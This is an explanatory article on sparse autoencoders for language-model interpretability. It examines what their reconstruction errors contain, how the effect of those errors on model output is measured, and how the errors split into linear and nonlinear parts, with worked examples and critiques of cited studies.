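# What sparse autoencoder reconstruction errors contain, and how to test for cross-layer superposition

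## What a sparse autoencoder keeps and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. Researchers hope that each learned direction corresponds to one thing the model represents, so that a person can see what the model is representing at a given point in a text. The sum never matches the original state exactly. The difference is the reconstruction error, which some researchers call "dark matter". An explanation of the model that uses only the learned directions leaves this error out.

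### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which depends on the token. Each layer then adds to the vector twice, once from its attention module and once from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). For each position, the attention module computes weights over the positions so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

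Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vectors after layer ℓ as $h_\ell$ and the layer itself as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

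This running sum is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so whatever layer 3 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between has added its opposite. (The formula omits a normalisation step, which for a fixed input acts roughly as a rescaling.) An "activation" can be the residual stream at some layer and position, or the output of a single attention module or MLP, and researchers train SAEs on all of these. Most SAEs cover only one such site, which is a limitation if several layers compute some features jointly, a hypothesis known as cross-layer superposition.

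### Features and superposition

Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses in its computation, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own fixed direction in activation space, and the activation is roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because it describes some representations badly.

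Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes individual neurons hard to use as units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Superposition would explain such neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, for features that cannot be negative. If only one feature is active, with strength 4, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are 4, −2 and −2. A ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the readout is exact even though three features share two dimensions. But if all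 three features are active with strength 4, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish it from an activation with no features. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several things can also arise in a network with enough neurons for every feature, so they don't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues found such neurons even in models trained to have only one neuron active at a time.

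### How the autoencoder works

If superposition does hold, a useful description of an activation needs more directions than the activation has dimensions. Let the activation $x$ have $d$ numbers and let the SAE have $m$ units, with $m$ much larger than $d$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Sae}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

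The encoder turns the activation $x$ into $m$ numbers, $z$, one for each unit. It subtracts a constant vector from $x$, takes the inner product of the result with each unit's row of weights, adds an offset, and applies an activation function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder reconstructs $x$ by summing the units' fixed output directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by $z$, and adding back the constant vector.

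The units are called latents, and the set of their directions is the dictionary. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature" because whether a latent matches something the model uses still has to be established.

Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of activations to make this loss small:

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)\rVert_2^2 + S(z)$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, is a penalty on activity. Some pressure towards sparsity is needed because, with more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents with a nonzero value. Engels and colleagues' experiments include an SAE for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B that has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, so fewer than one in two hundred latents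 are active on a typical token.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the latent values. Penalizing L0, the number of active latents, would be more natural, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training can't minimize it. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that latent values come out too low even when the latents' directions are right, because lowering an active latent's value reduces the penalty. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent values on each input. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$, keeps values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. It penalizes L0 directly and uses an approximate gradient for training.

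In all these designs the encoder is deliberately simple. Finding exactly the sparsest combination of known directions that yields a given vector is NP-hard. Bricken and colleagues reason that a language model cannot be solving this problem either, and that a stronger search might extract features from the activations that the model has no access to. Their choice is defensible, but a simple encoder will sometimes miss a better combination of the known directions.

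### The error term

The error has a one-line definition:

$$\mathrm{SaeError}(x) = x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)$$

Researchers measure the size of the reconstruction error across a dataset with the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than returning the mean activation every time. The unexplained fraction can be substantial even for very large dictionaries. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million latents. According to Shi and colleagues, these dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% may be unexplained.

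The error is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction, so the two always add up to the activation, however poor the SAE. This sum is therefore not evidence about the model. A person can inspect a latent's direction and the texts on which it is active, but the error is a vector of $d$ numbers with no parts or labels. It depends on both the model and the SAE, so a second SAE for the same activations leaves a different error. Circuit studies, which trace how parts of a model combine to produce an answer, often include the error as a single unlabelled unit, called an error node.

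A small example shows how misleading the remainder can be. Take an activation with three dimensions and three active features:

- Feature A has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 3.
- Feature B has direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 2.
- Feature C has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 1.

The directions of B and C have an inner product of 0.6. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions of A and B but not C, and the encoder takes inner products with those two directions. The latent for A then gets the value 3, which is correct. The latent for B gets 2.6, because C contributes 0.6 along B's direction.

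| Vector | Value | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 2.6, 0.8) | 16.4 |
| Reconstruction | (3, 2.6, 0) | 15.76 |
| Error | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| Actual contribution of feature C | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

The error holds under 4% of the activation's squared length, although the dictionary is missing one of the three features, C. The error is shorter than C's contribution and points about 37 degrees away from it, because the rest of C is in the reconstruction, where it inflates the latent for B. Training to minimise reconstruction error favours this inflated value, which gives an error with a squared length of 0.64. With B's latent at its true value of 2, the error would be (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a squared length of 1.

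A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the latents are right. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word takes over its role. In a simple mathematical version of this, the reconstruction is always perfect, and only the assignment of features to latents is wrong.

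### Three possible contents

There are three broad answers to what the error could hold, and a single error vector may contain all of them at once.

The error may contain features that the dictionary has not learned, like C above. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, suggest that SAEs recover frequent features better than rare ones. If the error contained only unlearned features, larger dictionaries and more training data should reduce it towards zero.

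The error may instead contain structure that a sparse sum of fixed directions cannot express, such as a curved feature. Suppose a model stores some quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE uses one active latent to represent it. With directions every 60 degrees, the nearest one can be 30 degrees off, which leaves an error of 0.5. With directions every 20 degrees, the worst error falls to about 0.17, but no finite number of directions reduces it to zero. Two neighbouring latents together would reproduce the point exactly, but the description would be less sparse. Shi and colleagues are therefore right to say that curvature does not by itself prove a permanent floor on the error.

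Dense structure is harder for an SAE to capture because it spreads over many directions on every input and has no short description. Gao and colleagues suspected that real activations contain some of it, so they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise as well. The error scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.04 on noise and −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. If these are read as plain power laws, doubling the dictionary removes about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on the real activations. A noise-like component in a real model would therefore remain in the error after almost any increase in width, though the comparison does not measure how large that component is.

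Finally, the SAE may have introduced the error itself. Shrinkage is the clearest example. If both latent values in the worked example came out 10% too low, the error would be (0.3, 0.26, 0.8), and two of its three numbers would come from directions already in the dictionary. JumpReLU SAEs are less prone to shrinkage, but Engels and colleagues still find that reconstructions from the Gemma 2 ones are about 10% too short. Latents that never activate also waste part of the dictionary, and the simple encoder adds further mistakes. Better training or a better encoder could reduce these errors, which reveal little about the language model.

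### Present in the error, or used by the model

Researchers usually test what information an error vector contains with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a named property from a vector. A probe might detect from the error vector whether a sentence is in the past tense, even if the model never uses that information. In a study of chess-playing models that Shi and colleagues cite, probes on a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing, scored 0.89 out of 1 at detecting castling rights, because those rights correlate with the move number and with surface patterns in the game record.

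A successful probe on an SAE's error does not prove that the SAE missed the property, unless the same probe does worse on the reconstruction. In the shrunken example, the first number of the error (0.3) is always a tenth of feature A's strength, so a probe on the error would detect A perfectly. But the dictionary has a latent for A, and the reconstruction also contains A.

A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that information is missing, because a nonlinear readout may still recover it. Suppose two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that the stored number is the strength of one minus the strength of the other. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, a linear probe can explain only half of the variance of either feature, while a readout with a ReLU explains about 99%.

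Interventions test whether the model uses something. The experimenter changes part of an activation, lets the later layers run, and measures the change in output. The experimenter can delete that part (ablation), replace it with the value from another input (patching), or amplify it (steering). How well a neuron detects something can differ greatly from how much the model uses that neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect French text in models of several sizes. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

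The simplest intervention on the error is to delete all of it by replacing $x$ with $\mathrm{Sae}(x)$. In the worked example, this sets the third coordinate to zero, which will change what a later layer computes if it depends on that coordinate, but not if it depends only on the first. If the model's output gets worse, we can't tell from this which of the three kinds of content was responsible. To show that the SAE missed a feature, an experimenter has to identify a component of the error with a particular property, change only that component, and see the model's behaviour change in the way expected from that property.

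## How much the missing part changes the model's output

Researchers use a substitution test to measure how much the reconstruction error affects the model's output. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction while the model runs on ordinary text, then compare the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified model. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token.

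The simplest comparison is the increase in cross-entropy loss. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so it is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and 0.69 for a probability of one half. This measure ignores the probabilities of all other tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes them into account. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the distribution after the substitution, then

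$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitution changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is 0.69 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

Within one family of SAEs, smaller reconstruction errors change the model's output less. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) varied dictionary size while holding L0 fixed, and found that both the KL divergence and the loss increase followed a power law in the squared error. This relation might not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

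### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

A raw loss increase is hard to judge in absolute terms, so many papers convert it into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{recon}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $CE_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the undisturbed model, $CE_{\text{recon}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zero ablation, which sets every number in the activation to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and a score of 0 means the loss is as high as with zero ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this score.

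The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look good because it uses zero ablation as the baseline. Zeroing the whole residual stream partway through a model ruins its predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, had a loss of 3.14 on the test text, and that one ordinary SAE raised it by 0.145. If zero ablation left the model guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, the loss would be 10.8 and the SAE would recover 98% of it. On the same scale, an SAE that scored 90% would raise the loss by about 0.77, which would cut the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities by more than half.

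*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* gives 80 to 99% as the usual range for good SAEs, and notes that at 80% the model performs like a much smaller one. The study also tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 questions from Lambada, a benchmark that requires the model to supply a specific next word. The unmodified model answered 26.6% correctly. Substituting reconstructions in early layers reduced accuracy only slightly, while substituting them in late layers reduced it appreciably more. The average loss on web text did not fully predict this pattern. The SAEs were trained on passages of 128 tokens, and their reconstructions became much worse beyond that length.

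A good score is also weak evidence that the latents match features of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder did only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence than fully trained SAEs. SAEs whose random decoder directions could change slightly during training closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

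Moving an activation in any direction might damage the model's output, whether or not the move removes something meaningful. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee therefore compared SAE errors with random errors of the same length. He used GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and residual-stream SAEs trained by Joseph Bloom with 32 latents per dimension, or about 24,600 each. Gurnee replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, at some distance ε from the original, and separately with a point at distance ε in a random direction. He averaged the effects over 2 million tokens.

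The reconstructions degraded the model's output far more than the random points did. Their KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer, and the ratio was similar for the increase in loss. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee found that shrinkage, the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be too short, did not explain the gap in the residual stream. He tested this by rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length while keeping its direction, and by stretching the reconstruction back to the correct length. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation at a single token, so it cannot come only from SAE errors at neighbouring tokens resembling one another and adding up while random errors cancel. In that test, the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of the random point on that token's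 prediction.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. Gurnee drew 500 random points around a single activation and repeated this for different texts. Many reconstructions changed the model's output about as much as a typical random point did, and others changed it far more. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the length of the error might not make the reconstruction more faithful to the model.

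### Which random directions are a fair comparison

That conclusion depends on the choice of random points. Gurnee's directions were isotropic, meaning that every direction in the 768-dimensional space was equally likely. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If most of their variation were in 50 dimensions, an isotropic displacement would have, on average, only 6.5% of its squared length in those dimensions. The rest would be in dimensions that may have little effect on later layers. An SAE trained on real activations would tend to make its errors in the directions where activations vary, so a gap would appear even if the errors were not unusual.

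Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that moving an activation in an isotropic random direction changes the model's output unusually little. Moving it towards a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations changed the output at a much shorter distance. Moving it towards a real activation from an unrelated text changed the output at a shorter distance still. They did not test SAE errors.

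Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the earlier baseline, which moved an activation $x$ towards another activation $x'$. That direction, $x' - x$, contains $-x$, so moving along it erases the original content as well as adding new content. An SAE error need not do this. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, which doesn't subtract $x$ and is still a combination of features if activations are sums of feature directions. With this baseline, real activations had hardly any more effect than covariance-matched random ones. Much of the gap found with the earlier baseline therefore probably came from subtracting $x$.

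Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test on GPT-2 small with the new baseline, which uses differences between activations. They reproduced the large gap between SAE errors and isotropic noise. The new baseline generally changed the model's output by an amount closer to that of the SAE errors, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal. The match was worse in other layers, and they did not explain why. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect "disappears" under the new baselines, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim reported.

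Gurnee's measurement therefore holds, but his interpretation is too broad. The error damages the model's output several times as much as isotropic noise does, so most of it can't lie in directions that the model ignores. But it doesn't appear unusually damaging compared with other displacements in directions that the model uses. A missing feature would produce this kind of error, but so would a latent with the wrong value, because that mistake also lies along a direction that the model may use.

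### Activation plateaus

An error's effect on the output is not proportional to its length. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, and the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic statistics, the output changed immediately. They call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, describe similar regions, which are absent in untrained models and have sharper boundaries in larger models and after more training.

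A possible explanation is error correction. In superposition, each active feature produces a little spurious activity along the directions of others, and a network that computes with such features needs to suppress it. The network would therefore suppress most of a random displacement, which adds a small amount to very many features, but not a displacement that adds a lot to one feature.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by displacing activations along pairs of directions and along mixtures of the two. They modelled the response to a displacement $v$ as a function of

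$$\sum_i w_i\,\lvert f_i \cdot v\rvert^{\,p}$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions and the weights $w_i$ are their sensitivities. If $p = 2$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to go further, by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. For directions that separate prompts differing in one concept, such as gender, the average exponent in Gemma 2 9B was 2.42. For the decoder directions of very active SAE latents it was 2.28, and for random directions 2.03. The result for concept directions held in five other models.

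At an exponent of 2.28, the even mixture has to go only about 4% further, and at 2.42 about 6%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect candidate directions bias the exponent downwards, and results from a toy network with known features support this. They also say plateaus may reflect a general robustness, or a tendency to pull activations back towards the region where real ones lie. A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, since their preliminary search for high-exponent directions found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

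Because of plateaus, the substitution test can miss features in an SAE's error. A short error may contain traces of many features and leave the output unchanged, while an error of the same length along one feature's direction may have a visible effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found mostly similar plateaus around reconstructions and real activations, with a small systematic shift in the point at which the model responds. This shift suggests that reconstructions lose some information.

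### Training the SAE on the model's output

If ordinary training puts the errors in the wrong places, an alternative is to train the SAE on the damage itself. Braun and colleagues did this with end-to-end SAEs. They kept the model's weights fixed, inserted the SAE's output into the model during training, and replaced the usual reconstruction term in the loss with the KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions. In a second version they added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

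| Training target | Latents active per token (L0) | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both kinds of output-trained SAE increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Using a larger dictionary or doubling the training data did not noticeably help the ordinary SAEs, so the advantage came from the training target.

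The SAEs trained only on output reconstructed the activations much worse at layer 6 and every later layer. The model therefore reached similar predictions from quite different internal states, possibly by a different computation. The penalty on later activations removed most of this difference in the later layers. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations in the direction of the errors of output-trained SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so a large error can have little effect on the output if it points in a suitable direction. They also found that the latents of these SAEs influenced the output no more than those of ordinary SAEs, although output training might be expected to find the most influential directions.

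Full output training takes a lot of compute, but most of its benefit is available with much less. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M on reconstruction as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, weighted to always equal the reconstruction term. This removed 20 to 50% of the loss increase, and at most sparsity levels it matched or beat full output training on the same amount of data. On a wider set of interpretability tests, some scores rose and others fell.

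*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) kept the SAE fixed and adapted the language model to it with low-rank changes, which add a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Karvonen tried this method, simple corrections to the SAE's output, and fine-tuning of the SAE itself. All of them reduced the loss, but combining them brought little further improvement, so they were probably repairing the same fault. Karvonen's most informative result about the content of the error is that a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Such a change can shift the latents' output directions only within a single plane, so it can't supply thousands of missing features. It could correct a distortion that the SAE introduced, or restore one or two dense directions that matter more to the output than to the squared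 error.

A more radical claim is that the error makes the model's predictions worse. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing activations with its reconstructions lowered the loss of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 0.20, for a loss recovered of 1.03. The method trains one SAE across several layers and chooses, for each token, the layer whose activation contributes most to the prediction. The paper attributes the improvement to removing components that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, the method uses the true next token to compute each layer's contribution, even at test time, so the choice of layer conveys information about that token that the activation doesn't contain. With nine layers to choose from, this information can lower the loss by up to 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), far more than the reported 0.20. A version that chose the layer from the model's own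 prediction would be a fairer test.

The error of an ordinary SAE is therefore functional only in the sense that deleting it changes the output more than isotropic noise would. Some of that effect comes from the SAE itself, because brief retraining removes it without adding latents. In Karvonen's experiments, 50 to 80% of the loss increase remained after retraining, and the cause of that remainder is still unknown. Finding it requires splitting the error, for instance into the part that a linear map of the activation predicts and the part that it does not.

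## The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error

Enlarging the dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but apparently not to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family, and fitted the error as a function of the number of latents. A power law plus a constant fitted much better than a plain power law, which falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. To find out what that constant consists of, Engels and colleagues split the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it can't.

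### The floor in the scaling curve

Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives the squared error of an SAE with $m$ latents, $k$ of which are active on each token. The error is normalized so that an SAE that always returns the mean activation has an error of 1.

$$L(m,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_m \ln m + \gamma \ln k \,\ln m\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \ln k\big)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain $m$, so it sets a floor that depends only on the number of active latents. With the fitted constants ($\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$), the floor is 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128. For an SAE with 16 million latents and 32 active, the full formula gives an error of 0.30, two thirds of which is the floor. The formula holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the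 activation. Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, which raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to public SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the fit for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(m) = 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

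This comes to 0.31 for 16,000 latents, 0.25 for 131,000 and 0.22 for a million. The constant is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone measured, so it doesn't prove that some error is irreducible. Shi and colleagues add that superposition theory doesn't imply irreducible error either. The known lower bound on interference between overlapping features applies to linear readouts of the features' strengths, but an SAE is nonlinear and isn't scored on how well it recovers those strengths.

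### Three regressions

The main experiments use Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations with 3,584 numbers each. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000. They also examined SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are R², the share of the variance in the target that the prediction explains, and $e(x)$ denotes the reconstruction error of activation $x$.

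One regression predicts how long the error is, from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_x \big(a^\top x - \lVert e(x)\rVert_2^2\big)^2$$

R² ranged from 70 to 95% across the SAEs, and from 86 to 95% at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues also tried simpler predictors (token identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss), which did much worse at most layers. Token identity beat the full activation only in the first few layers, probably because those layers mostly process single tokens.

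A more demanding regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$ with as many rows and columns as the activation has dimensions:

$$B^* = \arg\min_{B} \sum_x \lVert Bx - e(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here R² ranged from 15 to 72%, and it fell as the SAEs got wider or used more active latents. Engels and colleagues summarize this as "about half" of the error vector. But they average a separate R² for each coordinate, and Shi and colleagues warn that this average is not the share of the total error explained. Suppose an error has two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the regression explains 90% of the first variance and 10% of the second. The average R² is 50%, but the regression explains 82% of the total variance.

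The remaining regression compares two SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens and has a single free number:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \sum_x \big(c\,\lVert e_{\text{small}}(x)\rVert_2 - \lVert e_{\text{large}}(x)\rVert_2\big)^2$$

The fit was good for all pairs of layer-20 SAEs with about 60 active latents, though it weakened as the difference in size grew. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly those that a large SAE also reconstructs badly, so researchers can predict where a larger SAE will fail before training it.

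### Linear and nonlinear error

The vector regression divides each error into two parts:

$$\mathrm{LinearError}(x) = B^* x, \qquad \mathrm{NonlinearError}(x) = e(x) - B^* x$$

Adding the linear error to the reconstruction leaves only the nonlinear error unexplained. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error hardly changed with dictionary width when the number of active latents stayed fixed, and it fell when more latents were active. Wider SAEs had smaller errors because their linear error was smaller. The same held token by token. Nonlinear error did fall somewhat with width at layers 5 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, although few SAEs were available there for comparison.

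Some linear error also seems to persist, because the fitted floor for the total error is higher than the nonlinear error. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in length, so if the total FVU was 0.31, each accounts for about 0.16. By this rough calculation, most of the 0.186 floor would be nonlinear error, and about 0.03 would be linear error that remains however wide the dictionary becomes.

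Missing features should fall in the predictable part of the error, and distortions in the unpredictable part. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, suppose an SAE has learned only A and B. Its error is always the third coordinate of the activation, so a matrix that copies this coordinate and sets the others to zero predicts the error perfectly, whatever the strengths of the features.

Suppose the SAE has all the directions it needs, but its latent for A has a threshold of 1 and outputs zero below it. The error then equals A's strength when that strength is below 1, and drops to zero above 1. No linear map can reproduce this jump, but if A's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the best straight line still explains 31% of the error's variance. Part of the distortion can therefore be counted as linear error.

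### What the inference needs

Engels and colleagues set out the reasoning in a model of activations. It treats an activation as a sparse sum of $n$ features with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a dense term that no small set of directions can capture:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

The SAE learns the $m$ most common features, with slightly wrong directions $\hat y_i$ and strengths $\hat w_i$. Its error then has three terms:

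$$e(x) = \sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i \;+\; \mathrm{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i \le m}\big(w_i\, y_i - \hat w_i\, \hat y_i\big)$$

The reconstruction error consists of missing features, a dense term and error that the SAE introduces. Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error is mostly missing features and the dense term, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. This separation would be exact only if no linear map of the activation could predict any of the introduced error, and the missing features and dense term lay in a subspace orthogonal to the learned features.

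Shrinkage violates the requirement on introduced error. If reconstructions are 10% too short but otherwise correct, the error is a tenth of the activation, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Engels and colleagues tested for this by measuring the cosine between the predicted error and the activation. Pure shrinkage would give a cosine near 1, but they found about 0.5. Their linear map therefore does more than undo shrinkage, though some of the linear error may still be shrinkage.

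The requirement that missing features occupy a separate subspace is very unlikely to hold, because a dictionary of 16,000 directions almost certainly spans all 3,584 dimensions. A linear map can then separate missing from learned features only approximately, and whatever it fails to separate counts as nonlinear error. In the extreme case where two features share one dimension with opposite signs, a linear map leaves half of each unexplained, even if the SAE introduces no error.

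Engels and colleagues tested the inference on data for which they knew the answer. They took reconstructions from an SAE with 16,000 latents and treated them as if they were activations, so that the true features were the SAE's own latents. They deleted some latents to simulate missing features, added Gaussian noise to the activations to simulate the dense term, and added Gaussian noise to the reconstructions to simulate introduced error. Then they estimated both amounts of noise from the regressions. Introduced error was the level of the nonlinear error, and the dense term was the distance between that level and the floor of the total error. The correlations were high where they should be:

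| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense term | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Reconstructions | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Independent noise added to the reconstruction is unpredictable from the activation by construction, so the test assumes that introduced error is unpredictable instead of showing it. The errors caused by thresholds, shrinkage and wrong directions all depend on the activation.

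The test failed in a second simulation. Engels and colleagues summed about 100 random directions at a time, drawn from a set of 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space, and hid some of them to represent the missing features. They added no noise, so a valid test should have found no nonlinear error. It found some, and found the most when they hid an intermediate share of the features. Superposition would produce that pattern. With nothing hidden there is no error, and with everything hidden the error equals the activation, which a linear map can reproduce exactly. In between, the map has to separate hidden features from visible ones that overlap with them.

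Engels and colleagues suspect that random directions are too unlike those of a real model, and other work on synthetic activations supports this. But the successful simulation also had between 4 and 5 features per dimension, while the failed one had 25. Nobody knows the number for Gemma 2 9B. If it is high, a good part of the nonlinear error could after all be features the autoencoder missed.

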